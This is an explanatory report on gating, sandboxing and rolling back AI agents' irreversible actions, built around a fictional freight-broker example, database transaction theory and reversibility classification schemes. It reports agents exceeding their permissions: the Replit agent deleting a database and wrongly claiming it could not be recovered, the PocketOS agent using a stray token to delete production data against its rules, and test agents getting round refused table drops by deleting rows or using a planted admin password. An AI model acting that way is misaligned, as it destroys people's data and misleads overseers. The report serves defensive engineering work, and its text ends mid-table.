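# Sandboxing and Rollback for AI Actions with Irreversible Effects

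## What it means to hold an AI action before it takes effect

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Agents now book trucks, send messages, change records and move money, and some of these actions are irreversible. To guard against bad actions, engineers can keep an action from affecting the real world until a person or a program has checked it, using a sandbox or a hold. Or they can let the action happen and repair the result, using rollback if the old state is still available and compensation if it is not. Database designers worked out most of the ideas behind both approaches around 1980, with banks and airlines in mind.

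### From a proposed call to a real effect

A language model only produces output. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a schema, a formal description of the inputs the tool accepts. To use a tool, the model returns a structured request, known as a *tool call*, with the tool's name and input values. The developer's software reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, and its examples of tool actions include issuing a refund and sending an email.

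Any hold therefore has to go between the proposal and the action. The usual loop has no hold there unless someone writes one. Both companies' instructions have the developer run the calls when they arrive. Anthropic also supplies a component, the Tool Runner, that does this automatically, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* recommends the manual route only to developers who need custom control over execution.

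A model can also make several tool calls in one response. OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will, and offers a setting that limits the model to one call per turn, but this setting doesn't add a check before the call runs. For a few tools, the developer usually has no chance to hold a call, because Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and some code on its own servers and finishes them before the developer's software receives the response.

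*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for grouping an agent's tool calls into transactions. It points out that common orchestrators, the programs that run an agent's loop, treat a tool's effect as final when the tool returns. If a later step then fails, the earlier steps have already taken effect.

### A freight order

The following example is fictional. A freight broker arranges transport between companies that have goods to ship and the trucking companies, called carriers, that move them. The broker's agent finds that the truck assigned to a load will miss its pickup. It proposes four steps:

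1. Book a replacement carrier for $1,850. This includes the *carrier dispatch*, the order to send a vehicle for the load.
2. Release the driver, which means sending the signal that lets the replacement driver set off.
3. Text the receiver, the company waiting for the goods, a new arrival time.
4. Pay a $400 fuel advance, so that the driver can buy diesel before the carrier has earned its fee.

In an ordinary loop, all four could take effect within seconds. If the original truck then turns up on time, the broker has two trucks for one load, a receiver who expects the goods at the wrong hour, and $400 in somebody else's account. The entry in the broker's own database is also wrong, but the broker can easily change it back.

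How a developer divides actions among tools also affects where a hold can be placed. OpenAI recommends combining functions that the model always calls in sequence, which is sensible for accuracy. In the freight order, however, this would combine the booking and the driver's release into one call, so no hold could be placed between them.

### Why a database can cancel and a text message cannot

Databases group related changes into a *transaction*. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a group of changes that either commits, so that all of them last, or aborts, so that none do. Jim Gray, a computer scientist at IBM and later at the computer maker Tandem, took the idea from contract law, where parties negotiate and then a signature or handshake binds them all at once.

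Cancelling an unfinished transaction depends partly on a log. Each time the system changes a record, it also logs how to reverse the change. If the broker's database replaces one carrier's name with another's, the log keeps both names. To cancel the transaction, the system reverses the logged changes, starting with the latest.

The other is concealment. Gray's method is to hide a transaction's changes from all other transactions until it commits, usually by locking the records. Otherwise, a billing program could read the new carrier's name, issue an invoice and commit before the booking transaction aborts. Undoing the booking would then require undoing the invoice, but a committed transaction cannot simply be erased.

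The database can cancel a change because it still has the old value and nobody has acted on the new one. A delivered text message can't be cancelled this way. The broker's software cannot reach the copy on the receiver's phone, and the person who read it may already have sent the dock crew to lunch. The broker can send a correction, but a second message does not undo the first.

### Gray's "real" actions

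Gray sorted actions into three classes by what a system has to do about them when a transaction aborts. *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, do not need to be undone. *Protected* actions, such as ordinary database changes, are ones the system can and must undo. *Real* actions, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, cannot be undone. He also classed the commit itself as a real action. Mohammadi and colleagues trace their classification of agents' effects to Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978).

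*A Transaction Model* (Gray, 1980), which came between those two papers, gives the reasoning most clearly. Gray wrote that if a transaction gives away a $100 bill, that piece of paper exists and is beyond the system's control, and that eating a cake has no undo action either. He therefore divided a transaction's actions, numbered 1 to *n*, at *c*, the first action that has no undo. Actions 1 to *c* − 1 form the *prelude*. The system may run part of the prelude, reverse it and start again as often as it needs to. Actions *c* to *n* form the *commitment*, and once the system starts them it can only go forward.

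So *c* should come as late as possible. In Gray's method, which is 46 years old, the program writes each real-world action on a list of intentions instead of performing it immediately. When the program finishes and commits, the system first saves a durable copy of the list and then performs the actions on it. Until then, any action can be cancelled by deleting it from the list, which is the central idea of a hold.

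In the freight order, the text to the receiver comes before the fuel advance. If the actions run in that order and the payment fails, the receiver has already been told an arrival time that may no longer be true. Holding the text until everything else has gone through prevents this, because the text isn't sent if the payment fails.

Gray also described a weakness in the list. Performing an action and marking it as done are separate steps, so if the system crashes between them, it has no record of whether the last action happened. He therefore required that listed actions be safe to repeat, for instance by numbering messages and discarding duplicates. For a payment, the request has to include that number, now called an *idempotency key*, and the bank's system has to check it.

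Gray acknowledged a larger limit. He described a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer who then cancels the trip. The customer thinks of all the bookings as one transaction, but to the airline, its own booking was a complete transaction, and the travel agent cannot abort it alone. The agent can only reverse it with another transaction that cancels the reservation. Gray wrote that the concept of a transaction as he had defined it "crumbles under this example". He proposed that each booking return the details of its own cancellation, which the log would keep in case they were needed. If all else failed, the cancellation could be a message asking a human for help. Database researchers later called such chains of steps and cancellations *sagas*.

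The freight broker is in the same position as the travel agent, as are most AI agents that deal with other companies. Mohammadi and colleagues describe nearly the same case in software. An agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the email can't be unsent. Gray's single class of real actions is too coarse here because some actions are more reversible than others, but his rule of deferring any action that can't be undone still applies.

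### The terms, applied to the freight order

An *outside effect* is a change in a system or person that the operator does not control. All four of the agent's steps have one, but the accompanying changes to the broker's own database do not count as outside effects.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which an action can run without changing the real system. The agent could make its booking against a copy of the broker's load records, and the broker could see which entries would change. The broker could also check that the agent filled in the right load number, but not that a truck is available at $1,850, because the copy contains no real carrier.

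A *hold* delays the real action. The text to the receiver is written and addressed, but it stays unsent while it awaits a decision. Every action must pass through the *gate*, which allows, refuses or holds it. Held actions wait in the *outbox*, a durable list of outside effects that the system has prepared but not sent. The outbox derives directly from Gray's list of intentions. The agent's loop expects a result for every call, so the gate must return something while the action waits. In Mohammadi and colleagues' design, the agent receives an acknowledgment that the message is in the queue. If the reply instead reported the text as sent, the agent would plan its next steps on false information.

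*Release* means letting a held action go ahead. In freight, the word also means the signal that lets a driver leave, so the broker's software might hold a driver's release for ten minutes and then release it. Here "driver release" always means the signal to the driver.

The *commit point* is the moment after which whoever started an action can no longer withdraw it alone, so a hold is useful only if it comes before then. Once the replacement carrier has accepted the load, the broker needs the carrier's agreement to cancel, which the carrier may well give, perhaps for a fee. Gray compared the commit point to the moment in a wedding when someone says "I do." Either party can call off the wedding before answering, but whoever says "I do" gives up the right to back out unilaterally.

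*Rollback* restores the exact earlier state. It works on the broker's load record and on anything else the broker controls and has the old version of. Commercial tools offer it for agents. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a "rewind" feature from the security company Rubrik that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases and code. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that restoring the agent's own memory to an earlier checkpoint does not undo an email or a booking. It would only remove the agent's record of them.

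*Compensation* is an action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The broker cancels the carrier, asks for the $400 back and texts the receiver again. Even if all of that succeeds, the receiver has still had two contradictory messages and may trust the next one less.

### Permitted, correct, undoable

An agent's action raises three separate questions: whether the agent is allowed to take it, whether it is right, and whether anyone can undo it. People who discuss agent safety often conflate these questions, but answering one does little to answer the others.

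A mistaken action can still be reversible. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs. IT Brew reports that the agent had no permission to do so. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but Replit's checkpoints restored the data. An agent's own account of what it can undo is therefore poor evidence, and a system should get that information from somewhere else.

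A permission check would pass the text to the receiver because notifying receivers is part of the agent's job, but the text could still give the wrong arrival time, and no one can unsend it. Conversely, the $400 could go to the right carrier for the right load even though the broker never allowed the agent to spend money. Checking a call's format doesn't detect either problem. OpenAI's strict mode, for example, makes a call's values fit the declared schema. If the schema requires only a number, strict mode rejects a price spelled out in words but accepts $18,500 in place of $1,850.

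Reversibility matters mainly because it determines when the other two checks have to happen. If the agent enters the wrong carrier in the broker's own records, someone can find and fix the error easily that afternoon. For a bank transfer, or any action that Rubrik's Devvret Rishi described to IT Brew as "outside of your four walls of control", a check after the fact mostly establishes how much was lost. A hold only gives time for checking before the commit point. If a wrong text waits ten minutes in an outbox and nobody checks it, the error still goes out.

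Someone building or auditing such a system has to start by finding the commit point of every action the agent can take. They then sort the actions by how fully each can be undone and what undoing it would take, and check that sorting against what banks, messaging services and carriers actually allow. Whatever can run on a copy goes into a sandbox, and outside effects wait in an outbox. The operator then has to decide who or what may release those effects and how long they may wait. The time limit matters in freight, where even a careful hold on booking a replacement carrier can cause a missed pickup. The last step is to repair any errors that got through.

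## Finding the point at which each action takes effect

In the freight order, a hold on the $400 fuel advance may come far too late, even though that is where money leaves the broker's account. Suppose the agent uses a tool that edits load records to change the load's status to "assigned". Years ago, someone at the brokerage set up rules that respond to this status, so the transport software now orders the truck, sends the load to the driver's app, texts the receiver and pays the advance. The agent has made one tool call, which changed one word in the broker's own database. A gate on the payment tool would have nothing to check, because the agent never calls that tool.

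The carrier order still commits only when the carrier accepts it, but the text message commits as soon as it is sent. Saving the status change triggers both, so the broker can stop all four effects on its own only before that save, even though the change looks like an ordinary edit that anyone could reverse.

### What a status change can set off

Real transport software works in much this way. Oracle Transportation Management, a system for planning and tracking freight, lets administrators write rules that run by themselves. According to Oracle's *Automation Agent*, each rule names an event, an optional condition and a list of actions. (Oracle calls the rules "agents", but they are fixed rules, not AI.)

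Oracle's *Shipment Public Automation Agents* lists sample rules that come with the product. One, off by default, responds to certain new shipments by assigning a carrier, securing resources, generating an invoice and sending the shipment's details to the shipper. Another, on by default, notifies the parties waiting at a delayed stop and at every later stop about the delay. An AI agent could therefore notify customers just by recording that a truck is late. Oracle recommends switching off all the samples at installation, so an auditor has to check that they are off.

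Oracle's *Business Process Automation* includes an action that accepts a tender, the offer of a load, on the carrier's behalf. If a rule uses this action during booking, there is no pause between the offer and the acceptance.

Status changes also trigger messages to other systems. Oracle's *Transportation and Global Trade Management Business Events* describes software that sends a shipment's data downstream when the shipment reaches a specified status, and sends an update after any later change. If the broker restores the old status, that change may itself trigger an update, which complicates rollback.

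Other vendors document the remaining links in the invented chain, but none documents the whole chain. In Tai Software's product, a carrier's confirmation changes the shipment to "Dispatched". Zegelbone explains in *Driver Led Status Updates* that setting a load to "Dispatched" in the carrier app from the freight company Transfix can start text messages to the driver. LoadStop has a setting that pushes a load to the driver's app once the carrier accepts the rate. FleetWatcher lets each customer choose whether drivers get a message automatically on save or only when the dispatcher decides to send one. Because of settings like these, the same button in the same product can have different commit points at different companies.

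In retail software, a change in an order's delivery status can charge the customer. Shopify's *Payment authorization and capture* describes a setting that does this when the whole order is fulfilled. Merchants can also build their own rules. The events that can trigger a charge include order creation, a completed fraud check and even a cancellation, according to Shopify's *Capture payment*.

### Listing the routes to each effect

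It is safer to start an inventory from the effects of an agent's actions than from its list of tools, which would miss most of the points where actions take effect. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, a design for carrying security checks through a chain of software components, point out that email, a web request, a browser, a command-line shell and another agent can all leak the same data. A gate on the email tool alone therefore does little to prevent the leak.

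The same problem occurs in databases on a small scale. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents accounts that could not drop or empty a table in one command, and asked them to free disk space. In 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the database refused such a command and the agent then deleted rows from the same table, which the restriction did not prevent.

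The broker therefore begins by listing the effects that need a check: someone orders a truck, a driver sets off, an outsider receives information, money leaves, or data disappears. The broker then lists every route to each effect, starting with the agent's named tools and then anything the agent can reach through general-purpose tools such as a shell or a browser. This second list also includes every password and token in files the agent can read, along with what each one actually permits.

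The next job is to follow each route forward. The broker's staff read the automation rules, the scheduled jobs and the connections to other companies' systems, and keep going until they reach something the broker cannot undo alone. The commit point for the whole route is the earliest one they find. For the freight order, part of the result might look like this:

| What the agent can do | What follows without another call | Where the gate must act |
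|---|---|---|
| Set the load to "assigned" | Carrier order, driver's app, text to the receiver, $400 advance | Before the status change |
| Change the pickup time | An updated notice to the carrier | Before the edit |
| Add an internal note | Nothing | No hold needed |
| Run a shell command | Whatever the stored tokens permit | Unknown until someone checks the tokens |

Rules can depend on how a change arrives, so each action has to be tested as well as looked up in the configuration. Oracle's sample rule for new shipments runs only when the data comes from another system through an integration. A planner who created a shipment by hand as a test would see no carrier assigned and no invoice, and might conclude that creating a shipment is harmless. The test has to make the change through the same route the agent uses, in a system that cannot reach real carriers or customers.

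### Complete mediation and what breaks it

A gate protects against an effect only if every route to that effect passes through it. In computer security, this requirement is called *complete mediation*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states it as a rule that every access to every object must be checked for authority.

Zheng and Yang show that if even one reachable path to a protected class of effects avoids the checks, their guarantee fails for that whole class, however good the checks on the other paths are. When they left a direct alternative path open in a simulation, the harmful effect went through even though every check on the normal path still worked correctly.

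Credentials are the most obvious way around a gate. A token that permits more than the task needs lets the agent reach a service directly, and a limit on the agent's own account doesn't help if the agent finds someone else's password. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a table and gave restricted accounts to agents running on small open-weight models. The agents found and used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it found the password.

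Unlisted tools are hard to find, even for someone who wrote the whole system. For *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) built an operating system with a gate for agents' actions and at first claimed that the gate covered all 123 paths. In a later version, Son counts 59 paths, six of which reach protected resources without passing through the gate.

Scheduled jobs delay the effect of an agent's action. IBM's *Change shipment status* describes a timed job that changes a shipment's status and can be used, for example, to send the buyer a shipping notice. If the agent edits a record at noon and such a job runs at six, the notice goes out when the agent isn't running.

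Automatic rules in other systems can also act with more authority than the agent has. With Oracle's "Run As" option, an action that one user requests can run with another user's data access. A rule that the agent triggers may therefore change records that the broker has barred the agent from accessing.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the agent's actions in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

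The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It needed a token to do that and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deleting volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, which required no confirmation, to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database along with the backups on the same volume.

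*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's statement by Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's account of the request and the token's reach. The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have avoided such a broad token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens limited to a workspace or a project, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, but neither separates permission to change a domain from permission to delete a volume. Even a narrower token might therefore have been enough to delete the database if it covered the production project.

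According to Abdelwahab's post, when a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, during which the person could cancel the deletion. When a program sent the same instruction through the API, Railway deleted the volume immediately. A developer who had tested only the dashboard would have recorded a 48-hour window, which would have been wrong for the agent. An action's commit point depends on the route used to request it, so the inventory needs a separate entry for each route. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

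Accounts of the cause differ. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources and had been granted access to Railway. Crane's post mentions no such instruction and describes the agent finding the token by itself. In its written "confession", the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but, as in the Replit case, the agent's own account is weak evidence.

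Reports of the recovery differ mainly because the situation changed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had only a three-month-old backup to restore from, and Techzine reported that recent months' data could not be fully recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) includes Crane's April 27 message announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says that the customer got all of it back and that Railway keeps separate off-site backups. The deletion had still passed its commit point, because PocketOS could not use those backups itself and needed Railway's help to reverse it.

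### Where to put the gate

By Crane's account, Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited destructive actions, and the agent violated them. A rule in a prompt may make an agent less likely to propose a bad action, but it can't block the call, so it isn't a gate in the sense used here.

The orchestration code, which runs the model's tool calls, is the first place where a program can refuse one. It can base that decision on the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the default setups of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit all leave it to the developer to decide whether a particular call is authorized.

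Even there, checking one call at a time can miss the problem. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to a team chat. Each call looks reasonable. In the paper's tests on 45 risky tasks, checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14 before any harm was done, while Cordon, which checks a whole task before releasing its effects, stopped all 45. But a gate in the orchestration code can't check a call that doesn't pass through it. At PocketOS, the dangerous request was a command-line instruction, so a gate that approved tools by name might have recorded only another use of the shell.

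A gate below the tool can catch more of this. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and blocks unsafe ones before they take effect. It can stop a harmful operation inside a tool while letting the rest of the tool's work continue. A network gate can block connections to any service that isn't on an approved list. Neither helps much with the freight order's status change, because the agent is making a permitted edit on an approved system. That system then sends the texts and starts the payments from its own servers, which the broker's network controls don't cover.

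The remaining place to enforce a rule is in the tool itself or the service behind it. This is often the strongest option because a service can apply one rule to every caller, including one with a stolen token, but it has less information about the task. Kaya and colleagues compared restricted database accounts with a filter in front of the database that rejected dangerous-looking commands. The restricted accounts blocked every attempt to drop a table but no mass updates, since the agent needed permission to update rows. The filter blocked all the mass updates, although the same people had written both the filter and the mistakes used to test it. Neither stopped a cleanup meant for staging from running on production data. The command was permitted and looked normal, so only someone who knew the task could have recognized the mistake.

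A sensible design therefore makes the decision in the orchestration code, which has the context, and enforces it in the service, which accepts consequential changes only from the gate's account. The agent never holds that account's credentials. In the freight order, the broker could let the agent set a load to "proposed", a status that triggers nothing, and let only the gate change it to "assigned". *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyzes the PocketOS deletion as an insurance loss, similarly concludes that production credentials and deletion tools should be out of the agent's reach or require independent approval.

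### Checking the inventory

An auditor can test a finished inventory with a few tasks:

1. Pick one effect, such as a text to a receiver, and find every account, rule and job that can cause it.
2. Search everything the agent can read for tokens, and look up what each one permits, whatever its creator meant it for.
3. In a test system, use the agent's own access to try to cause each effect without the gate. Every attempt should fail.
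4. Compare the delay before a deletion becomes final in the dashboard, the API and the command line.
5. Make one status change by the agent's usual route and count the messages and payments that result.
6. Repeat these tests whenever someone adds a tool, a token or an automatic rule.

Some missed commit points will show up only in use. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for building rules into agent systems, proposes that an auditor should be able to take any action in an agent's records and find which checks applied, where they ran and what the results were. This works only for actions that somebody recorded, so the broker should also work backward from other companies' records. Every carrier confirmation, delivered text and bank payment resulting from the agent's work should match a release in the gate's log.

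The clearest sign of a missed commit point is an effect with no matching entry in the gate's log, such as forty payments on the bank statement in a month when the log shows none. Timing can also reveal one. If the receiver's text went out at 2:03 but the gate didn't release it until 2:10, something else sent it. Three messages after a single release suggest an automatic rule, and an effect that happens after the gate has refused it suggests a route that bypasses the gate.

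## Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

Besides where each action takes effect, the inventory needs to record what the broker could do if the action turned out to be a mistake. Gray's single class of "real" actions would include both a carrier booking with a $150 cancellation fee and a text message that nobody can unsend.

Researchers have proposed several finer scales for AI agents. The most detailed, in Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), has five classes.

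### The five classes

| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the freight order |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Looking up a carrier's rates |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private note in the load record |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost the broker accepts | Booking a carrier whose contract sets a $150 cancellation fee |
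| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside organization, or effort with no clear limit | Releasing the driver |
| R4, irreversible | No action is enough | Texting the receiver |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, passwords, service availability or the physical world. Releasing the driver is therefore R3, even if the broker can phone the driver a minute later. The $400 fuel advance could be R2, R3 or R4, depending on how the broker pays it.

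Each class has a suggested level of autonomy. The agent may take R0 actions freely, and R1 actions if it reports them. It needs approval for R2 actions that fall outside a pre-approved budget, and for every R3 action. It may never take an R4 action on its own, though a person can authorize one.

A call's class describes what happens when the call works as requested. The scheme therefore covers a text with the wrong arrival time, but not a fault in the messaging service that sends the text to 500 receivers. If a call has several effects, its class is set by the one that is hardest to undo. Changing a load's status to "assigned" would be R1 if it only edited the broker's record, but at this brokerage it also texts the receiver, so it is R4.

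### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for R1:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the full earlier state.
2. Whoever took the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first condition. The PocketOS deletion failed the second, because only Railway could restore its off-site backups. Under these definitions, the deletion was R3. PocketOS apparently didn't know about those backups at the time, so an honest inventory entry for the deletion would have been R4.

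Whether an action meets the third condition can change over time. Suppose the agent enters the wrong pickup time in a record that carriers can view on a web portal. Until a carrier opens the page, the broker can fully undo the error. After that, the broker can still correct the record, but a driver may already have planned around the wrong time. The broker often can't tell whether anyone has looked, so it is safer to assume that anyone who could see the change has seen it.

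An operator can sometimes move an action into R1 by saving the old state first. Under the scheme, the operator declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and the system must confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. A saved copy of a file can be used to undo the change to that file, but not a payment or message that the same action triggers.

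### One tool, several classes

A tool's name is a poor guide to its class, because the same database tool may read one row or delete a million. The text of a command can also be misleading, because one that starts with SELECT usually just reads data but can call a function that changes it.

Waghmare and Sufi therefore first assign each tool to the class of its broadest effect. Their classifier lowers the class only when a call's arguments match a narrow form that someone has already judged safer, so lacking an obviously dangerous word is not enough. It assigns any call it doesn't recognize to R4. The classifier gave the expected class in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this result shows that the code follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

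Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the setting as on the action's arguments. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to an unsaved draft when an agent closes a browser tab. They entered drafts in a test form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. In Chromium 158 and Firefox 160, text in a plain text box came back. In Safari 18.5, the final text came back only if the page had saved every change. Drafts in a rich editor, with formatting controls, were lost in all three browsers. The test setups differed between browsers, so the results don't prove that Safari caused the difference, but they show that closing a tab can be harmless or destructive depending on the page and the browser. Similarly, the standard way to undo a commit in the version-control system Git, which Waghmare and Sufi had labeled R1, did not fully restore the earlier state when a merge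 was pending.

The agent's earlier actions can also change an action's class. Fetching a web page normally changes nothing, but an agent that has just read the broker's customer list could leak it in the address of the page it requests. The classifier has an optional guard against this. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

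Tool developers have run into the same problem. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of `manage_files`, a tool that has to carry a destructive warning even when the agent only wants to read a file. The proposal, which became a formal draft in February 2026, would let an agent's software send the intended arguments to the tool's server before the call. The server would return a description of that particular operation, so users would see fewer needless warnings. The server's operator would still control the description, and a dishonest operator could describe a deletion as a read.

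### The registry of 536 tools

To apply their classes, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They used AI to help draft and check the labels.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
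| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that make changes, 115 are R4 and only 49 are in the two classes where recovery is fairly easy. These labels describe each tool's broadest effect, though, so a database tool that can run any command counts as R4 even if an agent mostly uses it for small corrections.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and gave ratings for 148. His rating matched the registry's label for 75 (51%), was higher for 67 and was lower for six. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and 139 of his ratings were suggestions from an AI system that he approved in batches. Nobody established the correct ratings independently, so the 51% measures agreement rather than accuracy, and a mismatch could be an error in either the label or the rating. For example, the AI had suggested R0 for a browser search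 tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Sufi's ratings matched 28 of 34 labels in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the overall match to about 74%, but this would still measure agreement, not accuracy.

Sufi's review left only one of the 31 tools labeled R1 in place, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Much of the disagreement in the review came from differing assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which are two of the three conditions for exact restoration. An auditor should therefore be most suspicious of entries labeled as exactly reversible.

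One rule in the scheme makes such disagreements likely. The scheme classes an action as R4 if its purpose is to tell an outsider something, but if a notification is only a side effect, it ignores the notification and classes the action by its main change. Changing a pickup time could then be R1 even though the software automatically notifies the carrier. That class is wrong for the freight broker, who should count automatic notices too, because the carrier may act on them just as it would on deliberate ones.

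Unclear definitions cause trouble for automated reviewers too. Cursor repeatedly ran the same cases through a classifier that allows or blocks its coding agent's actions. When the classifier allowed a case in some runs and blocked it in others, the usual reason was an underspecified policy or prompt.

### What standard tool annotations leave out

MCP already lets developers describe their tools with four yes-or-no hints. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains them:

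- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating the call with the same arguments is safe.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside systems or people.

If a developer leaves the hints out, the standard defaults to the worst case, in which the tool changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems or people. A server can also label a tool read-only when it actually deletes files, so the standard requires an agent's software to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

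None of the four hints covers how to undo an action, who can undo it, what that costs or how long the option lasts. Waghmare and Sufi still matched each combination of hints to the closest class. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other tool that reaches outsiders becomes R4. The remaining tools stay within a closed system, and the destructive ones become R3 and the rest R1. No combination maps to R2, because the hints can't represent a refund or a cancellation fee.

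They could compare this result with their own labels for 481 tools. The two matched for 363 tools and differed for 118, or 24.5%. Of those 118, the hints gave the higher class for 85 and the lower class for 33. The 24.5% isn't an error rate for the hints, because the labels are unverified drafts and the authors devised the translation from hints to classes themselves. All 13 R2 tools in the comparison were bound to differ.

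For an auditor, the most important differences are those that would change what the agent may do. If a gate requires approval from R2 upward, using the hints instead of the registry would remove the approval requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41 others. The registry lists ten of the 20 as irreversible, but their developers mark them as read-only, so these ten are a good place to start checking by hand.

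A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals to change the annotations, and whether servers should be able to supply annotations at call time.

### Reversibility as an inverse

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, take a more mathematical approach. They treat an action *a* as a function that turns the state of the world before the action into the state after it. The action is reversible if there is another action, *a*⁻¹, that exactly cancels it:

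exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id

The symbol ∘ means performing the action on the right and then the one on the left, and id is the function that changes nothing. If *a* has no exact inverse but a further action leads to an acceptable state, *a* is compensable. If no such action exists, or it costs too much, *a* is irreversible. A fourth class, which the paper calls idempotent, contains actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.

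The name "idempotent" is likely to cause mistakes, because it normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it is performed once or twice, as in the MCP hint. The paper's formula for the class, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) = exec(*a*), also expresses this usual meaning. Setting a load to "assigned" satisfies the formula, because doing it twice still leaves the load assigned, but the first change orders a truck. Anyone who builds a gate on this definition should check whether the action changes anything and ignore the formula.

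The definition also doesn't account for who can perform the inverse or who has already seen the change. The equation is the same for Railway, which could reverse the PocketOS deletion, and for PocketOS, which could not.

Zhai and colleagues use their classes to prove a limit on what an agent can do when a user changes a request partway through. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, no plan can avoid having to compensate for it. If the action was irreversible, no plan can fully satisfy the request. This follows almost immediately from the definitions. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't make a sent payment any easier to recover. To make changed requests easier to satisfy, developers have to build cancellation into the tools or postpone irreversible steps.

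The paper also defines a task's *reversibility ratio* as the share of its tools that either change nothing or are exactly reversible. Suppose the broker's agent has ten tools. Five look things up, one edits private notes, and the other four book the carrier, release the driver, text the receiver and pay the advance, so the ratio is 0.6. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least 40% of the agent's actions should have an unavoidable cost to reverse. That follows only if the agent uses every tool equally often. If it looks up forty rates and then uses each of the last four tools once, the share of such actions is about 9%.

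The schemes also disagree about messages. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses three classes (reversible, compensatable and irreversible) and likewise treats a mistaken notification as something a second message can offset. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to an outsider in R4. Each view fits some messages. A correction may be enough if the receiver gets the wrong arrival time and hasn't acted on it, but it can't make the receiver forget what another customer pays. A broker who isn't sure what a message will contain should use R4.

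### POLAR's score and its weakest step

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the label with a score from 0 to 1, which a gate can compare with a threshold. For each kind of business, a person first describes how the tools affect one another, using five relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes the action | *w* |
| T2 | The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if it holds, otherwise 0 |
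| T3 | Another tool offsets the action at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an outside effect, such as a message | 0 |

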